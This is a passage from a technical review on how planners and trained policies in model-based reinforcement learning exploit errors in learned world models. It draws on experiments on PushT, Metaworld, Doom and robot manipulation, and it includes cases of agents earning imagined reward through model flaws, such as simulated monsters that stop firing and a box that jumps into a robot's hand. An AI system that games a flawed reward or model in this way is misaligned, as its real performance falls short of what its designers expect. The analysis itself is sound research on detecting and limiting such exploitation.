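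In 95% of Metaworld tasks, at least one of 30 demonstration excerpts succeeded. Applying the same cost function to the excerpts' real outcomes would have selected a successful one in 80% of tasks. DINO-WM, which scores predicted outcomes, did so in only 50%, compared with 45% for a random pick. Offering it more excerpts lowered its success rate from 42% to 32% in the tasks where it ranked them worst, and raised it from 47% to 63% in the tasks where it ranked them best. Jia and colleagues sorted the tasks by ranking quality after the fact, so some difference of this kind was almost inevitable. Still, the result shows how a larger choice can hurt even when the type of plan stays the same.

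#### Changing only the model

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides their models' accuracy, so Jia and colleagues kept PushT, its tasks and its planner the same and degraded the two models by reducing the numerical precision of their predictors. At full precision, 22% of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. JEPA-WM was less affected, with shares of 38% at 5 bits, 73% at 4 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Because nothing else in the setup changed, this is the strongest evidence that prediction error itself changes how a planner fails.

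They also used the degraded models to test when a planner should stop relying on its model, by comparing two methods. One started CEM from 100 demonstration excerpts instead of random plans. The other averaged the 30 closest excerpts and executed the result without using the model. On 96 new PushT episodes, averaging solved 53 regardless of the model's precision. The warm-started search solved 86 with DINO-WM at full precision, 57 at 6 bits and 6 at 4 bits.

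On 168 new Metaworld tasks, with the models at full precision, averaging 30 excerpts solved 127 tasks. Having a model choose one of the same 30 excerpts solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Starting CEM from those excerpts solved only slightly more, 92 and 89 respectively. Averaging cancels some of the differences between excerpts without selecting any of them for a low predicted cost, so the model's errors cannot influence the choice.

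This result is limited evidence about planning in general, for two reasons. The excerpts were matched to the hand's goal position, and without this information, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Averaging good excerpts can also produce a bad plan. On Wall, the excerpts go through the door at different times, and their average solved 3 of 64 tasks, compared with 59 for the warm-started search.

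### Extra updates and longer plans

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the planning effort at a single decision. The planner is a small network of 1,505 parameters that repeatedly adjusts a plan using the world model's gradients. Chen tested 16 cases, combining eight PushT scenes with two related versions of the world model by Maes and colleagues. In each case, the agent replayed the same first ten commands. The next plan received 4, 8 or 12 updates, and all later plans received 8.

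The agent succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12 updates. Extra updates never turned a failure into a success, but they turned two successes into failures, both in the same scene. With one version of the model, going from 4 to 8 updates lowered the selected plan's predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3, but the agent failed. With the other version, going from 8 to 12 updates lowered the predicted cost from 21.7 to 7.5, and the agent failed again.

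This is consistent with exploitation, but two losses in a single scene are very weak evidence of a general effect. Chen also couldn't identify the cause. The predictions might have been wrong, the distance to the goal image might have been a poor measure of progress, or a later decision might have spoiled a good plan. A known-solution probe and a comparison with real outcomes would have helped separate these explanations.

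Chen also compared four complete controllers on 16 other PushT scenes:

| Controller | Scenes solved | Candidate plans evaluated in total | Planning and encoding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted iCEM, a variant of CEM | 2 | 73,177 | 49 seconds |
| Adam, a gradient optimizer | 7 | 4,318 | 218 seconds |
| The small learned updater | 8 | 1,230 | 59 seconds |
| LePlanner, a released learned controller | 16 | 216 | 6 seconds |

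Success rises as the number of evaluated plans falls, but this does not show that less search means less exploitation, because the controllers differ in much more than how much they search. LePlanner has 6.8 million parameters, its own training and its own rules for executing a plan, so its success may reflect what it learned rather than how little it searched.

iCEM may have done poorly because it searched too little. It evaluated about 500 plans per decision, while Jia and colleagues used 9,000. *WA-JEPA*'s planner likewise failed most PushT tasks when it ran only one round of CEM. Chen draws no conclusion about controller design from the comparison and notes that some of the scenes may have been in the world model's training data.

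A planner can also search harder by looking further ahead. *HaM-World* tests CEM with horizons longer than the normal 6 steps, using the same trained model, on four standard simulated control problems.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon tested | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
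| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |

Looking further ahead helped at first on two tasks, because a longer plan includes consequences that a shorter one misses. But planning 20 steps ahead gave worse results than planning 6 steps ahead on three of the four tasks, and performance collapsed on Finger, where a simulated finger has to spin an object. *HaM-World* attributes the losses to compounding prediction errors. On Finger, the squared error in the predicted latent state was 0.72 after 3 steps and 11.55 after 20. The model was trained on sequences of only 8 steps, so the longest plans relied on predictions much further ahead than it had been trained to make.

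A search failure could explain part of the decline, though. A 20-step plan has more than three times as many numbers to choose as a 6-step plan, but CEM apparently had the same number of samples for both, so it may have searched the longer plans less thoroughly. Scoring a good 20-step plan with the model would show whether CEM missed it or found a worse plan that the model ranked higher.

### What replanning corrects, and what it repeats

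One objection is that most planners use MPC, so they do not commit to a whole plan. *HaM-World* argues that a controller replanning at every step never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead, because each search starts from a real observation.

Replanning keeps errors in the predicted state from carrying over into the next search. It also limits the damage from errors near the end of a plan, since the agent never executes that part. These errors matter only if they change the first few actions.

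Replanning does not correct the model. If the model overrates a glancing push on PushT and the push fails, the planner searches again from the block's new position with the same model, so another glancing push may get the best score. Likewise, if a critic overrates certain states, every new search can steer toward them. Replanning also cannot undo some mistakes, such as when a robot touches a hazard and the episode ends.

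Each new search also selects the highest-rated plan from thousands of candidates, so the optimizer's curse applies again at every decision. If the errors change from one state to the next, the agent may pursue one overrated plan after another without completing any. Only further training on what the agent observes can correct the model itself.

In the available experiments, replanning made little difference. On 65 PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues compared executing one complete plan with searching again after every five simulator steps. Replanning raised the number of full successes from 47 to 50 but lowered the number of tasks in which the block itself reached its goal from 55 to 52. When they also let the planner choose from demonstration excerpts at each search, it fully solved 62. The model had ranked good plans correctly, so the replanning agent had mostly failed to find them. These results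 therefore provide little evidence about whether replanning fixes scoring failures.

Chen's agent also replanned from real images after every five commands. In the scene where extra updates led to failure, it did not recover, although it had up to 40 commands left. Chen did not check whether the later plans repeated the original mistake.

### When more search helps

More optimization helps when a planner fails to find plans that its model would correctly score higher. Cai and colleagues found this pattern with TD-MPC2 models. Using the same number of model evaluations for each method, they compared sampling more plans in each CEM round with applying a few gradient steps to the best plans. They tested 52 trained models on 32 simulated control tasks.

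An earlier test had shown that gradients greatly improved the predicted score on ten of the models. On those ten, the gradient steps raised the real return by an average of 67.8 points, on tasks where scores run up to 1,000. Nine of the ten were for controlling a simulated dog or humanoid. A three-step plan contains 114 numbers for the dog and 63 for the humanoid, so random sampling easily misses good combinations. On the other 42 models, the average gain was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to 3.4.

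The predicted score had improved for 51 of the 52 models in the earlier test, so most of these improvements made little difference to actual performance. Some models did worse with gradients, including one that lost about 41 points on a hopping task, though that estimate has a standard error of 24. The results did not suggest that gradient search generally hurt performance by finding more errors. This fits Younger's finding that planners with and without gradients had similar optimism gaps. However, the plans were only three steps long, which may have kept the errors small.

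The size of the predicted improvement was also an unreliable guide to the real gain. The two correlated strongly in the first 28 models, at 0.82, but when Cai and colleagues tested the relationship on 24 new models, the correlation was 0.16 and not statistically significant. The predicted score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether further search is worthwhile.

Earlier work also found that extra search often adds little. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick et al., 2021) studied MuZero, an agent that searches a tree of possible moves with a learned model. It found that shallow trees with simple rollouts worked as well as more complex searches except on the most difficult reasoning tasks, and that planning was most useful during training.

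Together, these experiments suggest that the effect of more search depends on which plans it finds. More search helps when it finds good plans that the model ranks first but a shorter search missed. Once the search regularly finds bad plans that the model ranks above good ones, searching further mostly improves the predicted result and leaves the real one about the same. It becomes harmful if it reaches plans with much larger model errors, for instance by moving away from the training data or predicting too far ahead. The evidence for harm is still limited, because the clearest decline, in *HaM-World*'s longest plans, may partly be a search failure.

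None of this shows that a trained policy would do better with the same model. Policy training also compares many predicted returns and favors whatever scores well. If policies exploit the model's errors less, the reason must be how they differ from a search over separate plans.

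## Why one policy for many states may exploit less

A policy's weights determine its actions in every state at once, whereas a planner treats each state as a separate problem. The argument that policies exploit less rests on this difference:

1. A planner chooses separately in each state. If the model overrates an action in one state, the planner can take it there without changing what it does anywhere else.
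2. A policy shares its weights across states. An update that makes the overrated action more likely in one state tends to make it more likely in similar states too, where the model may correctly predict a bad result.
3. Training judges a policy by its predicted return over many states, so an error in a few of them has little influence on the result.
4. A planner can therefore exploit every isolated error, while a policy leaves most of them alone.

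Suppose a PushT model wrongly predicts that a glancing push will work when the block lies at one angle. A planner uses that push whenever the block is at that angle. A policy that responds only coarsely to the angle would also have to use glancing pushes at nearby angles, where the model correctly predicts that the block will spin away.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives some support for the claim about planners. It notes that gradient planning selects actions only to improve the planning objective, whether or not they resemble the expert behavior in the training data, so its plans often leave the region where the model is accurate. But a planner can exploit only the errors its search finds. CEM's failures on PushT were mostly search failures, so it could also miss a narrow error in the model.

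### A hundred states and two actions

An invented example shows when sharing one policy across states helps. An environment has 100 equally common states. In each state, the agent chooses once between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 0, with no later consequences. The model values the safe action correctly in every state. It values the risky action at 1.5 in a fraction p of the states, the flawed ones, and correctly at 0 in the rest.

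A planner takes the risky action in exactly the flawed states, so its real average is 1 − p. Suppose instead that a policy must choose the same action in every state. The model predicts an average of 1 for the safe action and 1.5p for the risky one, so training settles on the safe action if p is below two thirds and on the risky action if p is above it.

| Flawed states | Method | States where it takes the risky action | Predicted average | Real average | Optimism gap |
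|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (p = 0.1) | Planner | 10 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 10 (p = 0.1) | Uniform policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 (p = 0.7) | Planner | 70 | 1.35 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 70 (p = 0.7) | Uniform policy | 100 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

With 10 flawed states, the policy exploits none of the errors and the planner exploits all of them. With 70, the policy does worse than the planner because it also takes the risky action in the 30 states where the model is right. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* describes a planner as checking each decision against the world model before executing it, and in those 30 states the check is correct. The optimism gap is the same for both methods, but the policy loses more real return.

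The uniform policy also benefits from the assumption that the safe action is best everywhere. Suppose there are 10 flawed states, and in 30 others the model correctly predicts that the risky action is worth 1.5. The planner averages 1.05, while the policy still plays safe everywhere and averages 1. The best possible average is 1.15. The planner loses 0.10 to exploitation. The policy exploits no errors but loses 0.15 because it cannot take the risky action in only the 30 good states.

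Real policy networks fall between these extremes, since they can distinguish some states but not others. For example, a policy might be able to choose a different action for each of ten groups of ten states. If each group contains one flawed state, the errors don't change the policy's actions. If all ten flawed states are in the same group, the policy takes the risky action there, just as the planner does. Sharing an action across states helps only when the policy can't separate the flawed states from the accurate ones.

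The number of flawed states also matters less than how often training encounters them. If imagined rollouts spend 70% of their time in ten flawed states, those ten states make up 70% of the policy's training experience. In most tasks, actions affect which states come next, so a single error can change behavior in distant states. If a maze model wrongly predicts a large reward in one corner, heading for that corner can look best from everywhere else in the maze, so a policy can exploit the error without treating any state as a special case.

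### What a smaller set of policies can guarantee

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general bound on the loss from choosing within a restricted set of policies. As before, J is a policy's real return and Ĵ its predicted return. Let π* be the best policy of all, ρ the best policy in the restricted set, and ρ̂ the policy in the set with the highest predicted return. Let E be the largest difference between real and predicted return, in either direction, for any policy in the set. Then

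J(π*) − J(ρ̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(ρ)] + 2E.

In other words, the loss is at most the cost of restricting the set plus twice the largest value error within it. The proof splits the loss into four parts:

J(π*) − J(ρ̂) = [J(π*) − J(ρ)] + [J(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ)] + [Ĵ(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ̂)] + [Ĵ(ρ̂) − J(ρ̂)]

The difference Ĵ(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ̂) cannot be positive, because ρ̂ has the highest predicted return in the set. The differences J(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ) and Ĵ(ρ̂) − J(ρ̂) are value errors of policies in the set, so neither can exceed E. Adding these limits gives the bound.

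As policies are added to the set, the loss from restricting the choice of policy shrinks or stays the same, while the largest value error grows or stays the same. A medium-sized set may therefore give the best guarantee.

The bound does not explain the uniform policy's advantage in the 100-state example. Always taking the risky action gives the largest value error, with a predicted average of 1.5p and a real average of 0. Both the uniform policy and the planner could behave that way, so E is 1.5p for both. The safe action is best everywhere, so the restricted set still contains the best policy, and the bound on the loss is 3p in both cases. At p = 0.1 this allows a loss of 0.3, while the planner loses 0.1 and the uniform policy loses nothing. The theorem limits the loss, but choosing from a smaller set does not necessarily reduce it.

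#### Shorter horizons as a restriction

Arumugam and colleagues generalized an earlier result about how far ahead an agent should look. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that estimates a model from data and computes the best policy for that model. They asked what happens when the agent computes this policy using a discount γ smaller than the real discount γ′, so that later rewards count for less than they should.

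They showed that if the rewards are fixed and the transitions can be anything, fewer policies can be optimal when γ is smaller. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies that always choose the same action in the same state. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can be optimal, provided there are no ties. As γ increases, more policies can be optimal, and those that could be optimal at a smaller γ still can be. For γ close enough to 1, at least 256 can be optimal, unless every state offers the same highest reward.

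Let K be the number of policies on the list, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and R the largest possible reward. If the model comes from n samples of each state and action, then with probability at least 1 − η,

loss ≤ (γ′ − γ)R / [(1 − γ′)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2SAK/η) / 2n].

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which is zero when γ equals γ′. The second term bounds the loss from model error. It grows with γ, both because K increases and because errors affect more of the future, and it shrinks with more data.

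The formula is very loose. Arumugam and colleagues evaluated it for random environments with 10 states and two actions. Its guarantee was best at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, at the full discount with more than 900,000, and at an intermediate value only between those amounts. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, say the formula is loose because it leaves out the structure of the environment. Their own bound includes, for example, how much the choice of action changes the next state. If it changes little, looking only a short way ahead reduces performance only slightly. Their bound is tighter than the formula when the model is accurate enough, particularly for γ close to 1.

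In experiments, the trade-off appeared with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of the same size and built models from 2 to 20 samples of each state-action pair. As γ increased, the predicted value of the chosen policy kept rising, while its real value peaked at an intermediate γ and then fell. The best γ was higher when the model had more data. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to a series of related tasks, where data from earlier tasks improve the model and allow a longer horizon.

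Random actions can have a similar effect. Arumugam and colleagues computed the best policies that act at random with probability ε, reasoning that noise makes it harder to tailor behavior to the model's errors. An intermediate ε worked best in the real environment, and the best value fell as the model became more accurate. Many actors also train with somewhat random actions, which may protect them from errors that only a precise sequence of actions could exploit. A planner could get similar protection by adding noise when it scores its plans.

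Planners can also benefit from restriction. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a method that searches a tree of possible futures at each decision, on RockSample, a simulated exploration task. UCT had an accurate simulator but could draw only a limited number of samples from it, so its estimates were imprecise. It earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The theory therefore supports limiting the choice of behavior when predictions are unreliable, which a planner can do by searching less deeply, but it gives no reason to prefer a trained policy whose network is large enough to represent almost anything.

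### Large networks can fit local errors

Arumugam and colleagues tested the effect of policy network size in Lunar Lander. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each while a policy was learning to land, and used them to train a model with two hidden layers of 32 units. They then trained new policies inside this model, each with one hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units, and averaged the results over 40 runs.

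Returns in the model kept rising as policies got wider, but performance in the real simulator declined once the hidden layer had more than about 250 units. This is direct evidence that a trained policy with enough capacity can learn behavior that works only in the model. It also supports the idea that restricting a policy reduces exploitation.

The experiment cannot show that policies exploit model errors less than planners, because it included no decision-time planner. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. A wider network can represent more behaviors, but it may also be easier to train, so the larger policies may have optimized the same flawed objective further. Training narrow and wide policies to the same predicted return would help separate these explanations.

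A width of 250 units is not a general threshold either. With Lunar Lander's eight inputs and four actions, a network of that width has about 3,250 parameters. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2021) uses policy networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, which have more than 65,000 weights between those two layers alone. These networks may well be able to single out small groups of states, but whether they do depends on how they are trained and how often those states come up.

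### Errors that many states share

The earlier estimate of the optimizer's curse can show how much sharing one policy across many states reduces the bias. If the errors in predicted returns are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, picking the plan with the highest predicted return from 9,000 equally good plans produces a bias of about 4.3σ.

Suppose a policy has to behave alike in 100 states, and training compares possible behaviors by their average predicted return. If the errors are independent across states, they mostly cancel, and the error in the average has a standard deviation of only σ/10. Comparing even a billion behaviors would then produce a bias of 0.64σ, so in this case sharing one behavior across states matters far more than the size of the search.

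But if half of the error variance is common to all 100 states, averaging does not reduce that half. The standard deviation of the average is then about 0.71σ, and the bias from a billion comparisons is 4.6σ, slightly more than the planner's. With only 9,000 comparisons, the policy's bias would be 3.0σ, so sharing one policy across states still helps, but a much larger search can offset the benefit.

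A learned model could plausibly make the same error in many states because it is also a network that shares weights across states. If a PushT model underestimates the friction between the block and the surface, it will probably make similar mistakes wherever the pusher touches the block. Pushing too gently could then look good in many states, and a policy can easily learn a habit like that.

Policy training may also examine far more rollouts than a single search does. For instance, 100,000 updates with 256 imagined rollouts each use 25.6 million rollouts, about 2,800 times as many as one CEM search on PushT. Each update only estimates how to change the current policy slightly, so training does not test 25.6 million separate policies. But the changes accumulate in the same weights, whereas CEM mostly starts over at each decision. Training therefore has many more chances to find an overrated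 behavior that is too rare for one search to find.

### Exploiting less by optimizing less

A policy might also exploit the model less simply because it is worse at maximizing predicted return. The amortization gap measures this shortfall. It compares the action that a policy network produces in a state with the best action one could find by optimizing for that state directly:

amortization gap = predicted value of the optimized action − predicted value of the policy's action

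In the 100-state example with 10 flawed states, the same learned estimate gives a predicted average of 1.05 for the planner and 1 for the uniform policy, so the policy's average gap is 0.05. Closing this gap would lower the policy's real average from 1 to 0.9. A gap can therefore protect a policy from errors in the estimate, but it can also mean that the policy is missing good actions.

Marino and colleagues tried to reduce the gap with a policy network that refines its output. The usual "direct" network maps a state to an action distribution in one pass. Their iterative network starts from a standard distribution and receives the gradient of the predicted value, which indicates how to improve the distribution. It then outputs a better distribution and repeats the process, normally five times per decision. The method lies between a trained policy and a planner, because a trained network carries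 out a short search in every state.

Most of their experiments involve no world model. A critic estimates the return directly, so the policy can exploit only the critic's errors. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, since its training target adds an observed reward to its estimate for the action the policy would take next. If the critic overrates that action, the target becomes too high, and the error can spread to earlier states. A better optimizer finds overrated actions more easily.

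To counter this, Marino and colleagues use two critics and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

estimate used for training = average of the two critics − β × half the difference between them

If the critics predict 10 and 14, β = 1 gives 10, the lower prediction, while β = 2.5 gives 7. With β = 1 for both kinds of policy, the iterative policy's critic overestimated returns more than the direct policy's did. Raising β to 2.5 reduced the overestimation.

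*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* measured how much the critic overestimated returns, using 100 state-action pairs collected with a uniformly random policy. As its appendix explains, the critic's estimates for these pairs were compared with returns sampled in the real environment at different points in training. Because the actions were random, the measurement does not show the optimism gap for the actions the policies actually chose, or whether those actions were worse than the alternatives. Each policy also had its own critic and data, and the reported spread is across the 100 pairs, not across repeated training runs. The result supports the concern that stronger optimization makes a critic's errors worse during training, but it is only indirect evidence about exploitation.

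*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) also warns that a policy that better optimizes an inaccurate value estimate may perform worse in the real system. It notes that direct policies can have this problem too if they optimize too much early in training, but that iterative policies make it worse.

#### More optimization after training

Marino and colleagues also applied extra optimization to trained agents, which comes closer to testing exploitation because the critic no longer changes. Adding 50 gradient steps per decision to the direct policy didn't noticeably change its real performance. Doubling the iterative policy's refinements from five to ten reduced its estimated amortization gap but generally didn't improve its real return, just as larger CEM searches on Metaworld improved predicted results but not real ones. Performance fell slightly on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d,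 in which simulated bodies run or walk.

The small effect is not surprising, since the estimated gaps were small compared with the predicted values. By this measure, the direct policy already optimized its critic nearly as well as it could, which weakens the suggestion that policies exploit errors less because they optimize less.

However, Marino and colleagues estimated the gap only locally, by starting from the policy's own output and following the gradient for 100 steps. They stayed close because a critic is usually more accurate near the current policy and may greatly overrate actions further away. A planner that samples widely could reach those actions, so it might still find much to exploit even when the estimated gap is small.

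Better optimization helped more during training. The iterative policy matched or outperformed the direct one on all eight tasks in the main comparison, and more refinements per decision generally improved results. Marino and colleagues attribute this mainly to better exploration, which also gathers data that can correct the critic. The comparison was not entirely even, because the iterative policy used a β of 1.5 or 2.5 and the direct policy a β of 1, but Marino and colleagues report that raising β did not help the direct policy.

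#### A critic trained for different behavior

Some planners may look worse than policies because their critic estimates the return of a separate policy network. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the critic's estimates become unreliable when the planner behaves too differently from that policy. This possible cause is unrelated to shared weights or optimization strength.

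Such errors may also take longer to correct. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that a policy which follows the critic goes straight to an overrated state, where new experience reveals the error. A planner that looks several steps ahead may go elsewhere, so the agent never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. The error can then distort later searches that do reach the state. A planner could therefore exploit more errors than the policy even if the policy network were large enough to treat every state separately.

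## Exploits learned in training, and how long they last

Trained policies exploit errors in their learned models, even though the same weights have to choose actions in many states. The clearest cases come from a video game in 2018 and from robot experiments in 2026. A policy can also keep the behavior it learned by exploiting a model after someone corrects or deletes that model.

### An imagined game of Doom

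In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely on a model's predictions of a scene from the video game Doom, then tested it in the actual game. The model predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die in that frame.

The controller learned to move in ways that made the model's simulated monsters stop firing. The trick was useless in the actual game because monsters there don't respond that way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, says such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network."

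The controller was tiny, so even a small policy can exploit a model's errors. Stopping the monsters helps in nearly every state, and a small network can represent that behavior as easily as a good one. The training method, CMA-ES, also resembled a planner's search. It samples many settings of the controller's weights and shifts its sampling toward those that score best, much as CEM does with action sequences.

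Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. Their model samples each next frame from a range of possibilities, and raising a setting called the temperature widens that range. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that a higher temperature made the imagined game harder than the actual one and helped keep the controller from exploiting the model's flaws. Controllers that did well at higher temperatures also generally did better at the normal setting. A likely reason is that a trick that depends on one exact sequence of frames fails when the frames vary. The controller could still exploit an error that appears in every sampled future.

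### A box that moved by itself

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They first trained a world model to generate video of what the robot's camera would see, using 16.5 hours of "play" in which the robot moved around and handled things without a fixed task. The policy then learned entirely inside this model, without demonstrations.

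The policy found at least two exploits. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. Both are exploitation in the strict sense, because the policy chose them even though it could have reached for the handle, as later policies did.

Amigo and colleagues used such policies to find and repair the model's errors:

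1. Train a policy in the current model until it earns high returns through an error.
2. Run this policy on the real robot and record what actually happens.
3. Fine-tune the model on the play data and all the recordings collected so far, with a new reward predictor.
4. Train a policy in the repaired model, and start again if it finds another exploit.

They went through seven rounds, each adding 0.19 to 1.00 hours of recordings, for a total of 4.4 hours, or about a fifth of the final dataset. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for places where it predicted badly, and the team collected more data there.

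After the seven rounds, the policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, so training in the model had no clear advantage on this task. PPO, trained in the same repaired model, succeeded once. PPO may have found exploits that the main method did not, or it may only have learned too little, and we can't tell which from the success counts alone. Amigo and colleagues show video predictions from before and after the repairs but give no real-world success rates from before the repairs, so it is also unclear how much the repairs contributed.

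### Imagined success and real success

The humanoid's exploits were easy to recognize on video, but more often an exploit is subtle, such as a grasp that is slightly too loose but that the model shows as a success. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of error to the choice of training data. Video models for robots learn mostly from human demonstrations, nearly all of which succeed. A model trained on few missed grasps tends to show misses as successes, so a policy trained in it earns reward for grasping badly.

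Yin and colleagues had a robot arm play with objects for 30 hours without supervision. One network proposed tasks and another carried them out, and the recordings included many slips, collisions and missed grasps. They then fine-tuned policies in two learned models, one trained on these recordings and the other on demonstrations, and tested each saved policy in 20 real trials. On two example tasks, training in the play model raised real success rates by up to 65%. Training in the demonstration model helped less. It became unstable when the policy began to exploit failures that the model did not detect, and real success fell.

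The demonstration data covered only 6 hours, so some of this difference may come from the amount of data. But with 6 hours of each kind, the play model still predicted missed grasps more accurately. The policies could exploit the model even though they had little freedom. Yin and colleagues froze a policy trained on demonstrations and trained only a small network that picks the random noise from which this policy generates its actions.

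An appendix to *PlayWorld* reports that several policies learned actions in the demonstration model that earned high predicted reward but made no sense in reality. These policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the useless actions belonged to states that never arise on the real robot. They also saw long fine-tuning improve results in the model while lowering real success. They recommend stopping early based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its starting behavior. They give no success rates for either observation.

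#### A model that falls behind its policy

As training changes a policy, the policy does things that are rare in the world model's data. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Most of their tests use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in which the true outcome of every action is available. The policy's success in the world model could keep rising while its success in the LIBERO simulator lagged behind. When they updated the world model with new experience from the partly trained policy, the gap narrowed.

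Another experiment tested whether the source of the extra data mattered by varying the trajectories used to train the model. The starting policy succeeded in 50.0% of episodes, averaged over two groups of tasks.

| Trajectories used to train the world model | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
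| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the partly trained one | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 trajectories from the starting policy added 1.7 percentage points, while 1,000 from the partly trained policy added 6.7. The extra data therefore helped more when it covered behavior the policy had learned during training.

*WoVR*'s second remedy is to start some imagined rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, rather than starting them all at the beginning of a task. The model then doesn't have to predict everything leading up to that point, so fewer errors accumulate. Average success was 82.5% with this step and 79.7% without it.

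On real robots, the full method raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one, with 30 trials per task. *WMPO*, an earlier method without these safeguards, reached 64.5% and 18.9%. The widening optimism gap between imagined and actual success doesn't mean that training made the policy worse. Even the version with the least data, which never received an updated model, did far better than the starting policy, so a policy can exploit some model errors and still improve.

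#### Paying less for doubtful successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model as it is and reduce the reward for predictions that look unreliable. They train a detector to estimate how far each eight-frame clip departs from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. With H for this score and R for the predicted reward, the policy receives

adjusted reward = (1 − αH)R.

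At α = 0.3, a false success with a score of 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward, and at α = 1 it keeps half. Either way, it gets more reward than a failure recorded as one, which gets none. The discount therefore works best when the policy sometimes really succeeds, because a real success then gets more reward than a false one.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance) on 50 clips that people had checked, 18 of which they had marked as hallucinated. A measure of image quality reached only 0.31, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate a correct prediction. But the detector is also a learned network, and a policy that trains against it for long enough could in principle find the errors it misses.

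The effect on policies was mixed. All policies trained for 200 steps at α = 0.3, and the comparison without the discount used the same world model design.

| LIBERO tasks | Starting policy | Trained without the discount | Trained with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

With α = 1, the success rate on Goal tasks rose to 66.2%, but this setting was chosen by looking at the test results, which tends to overstate how well a method works. On a real humanoid, the discounted policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the starting policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

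The intermediate results on Object tasks are more relevant to exploitation. Without the discount, success was 50.4% after 80 training steps, 54.2% after 120 and 49.6% after 200, while with the discount it stayed between 52% and 53%. A late decline like this would be expected if the policy had started to learn the model's errors, and it matches what Yin and colleagues saw in long training runs. But it appeared in only one of the three groups of tasks, and success on Goal tasks kept rising without the discount.

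### What happens to an exploit after training

How long an exploit lasts depends on what happens to the model and the policy after the policy learns it. Suppose a PushT model predicts a value of 1.5 for a glancing push when the block lies at a certain angle. The push is actually worth 0, while a slower push is worth 1, as the model correctly predicts. A policy trained in this model chooses the glancing push 99% of the time at this angle, and a planner using the same model chooses it too.

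| What happens next | Choice when the block next lies at this angle | What removes the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone discards the model and freezes the policy | Almost always the glancing push | Nothing |
| The policy goes on training on real data | The glancing push, until enough updates have changed the policy | Real failures |
| Someone repairs the model and retrains the policy | The glancing push until the retraining takes effect, then the slower push | New imagined rollouts |
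| Someone repairs the model under a planner | The slower push | The repair |

#### The model is gone and the policy is frozen

During training, an update based on the prediction of 1.5 changes the policy's weights and makes the glancing push more likely. The policy keeps this preference after training without needing the prediction again, and nothing in the weights marks the preference as the result of a mistake. Deleting the model stops it from producing new exploits but does not remove those the policy has already learned.

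The policy also gets no correction while it acts, because it computes each action from the current state without comparing any prediction with the outcome. If the push fails and the block returns to the same angle, the policy is as likely to choose that push again as it was the first time.

Some exploits do no damage because the real environment never triggers them. This fits Yin and colleagues' explanation of why some exploiting policies still worked well on a real robot. When the imagined box jumped into the humanoid's hand, for example, the policy could also have learned how to carry it from there. The real box stays on the table, so the robot never uses that carrying behavior. But it can move its empty hand into a lifting pose at any time, so that part of the exploit still appears on the real robot.

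#### The policy goes on learning from real data

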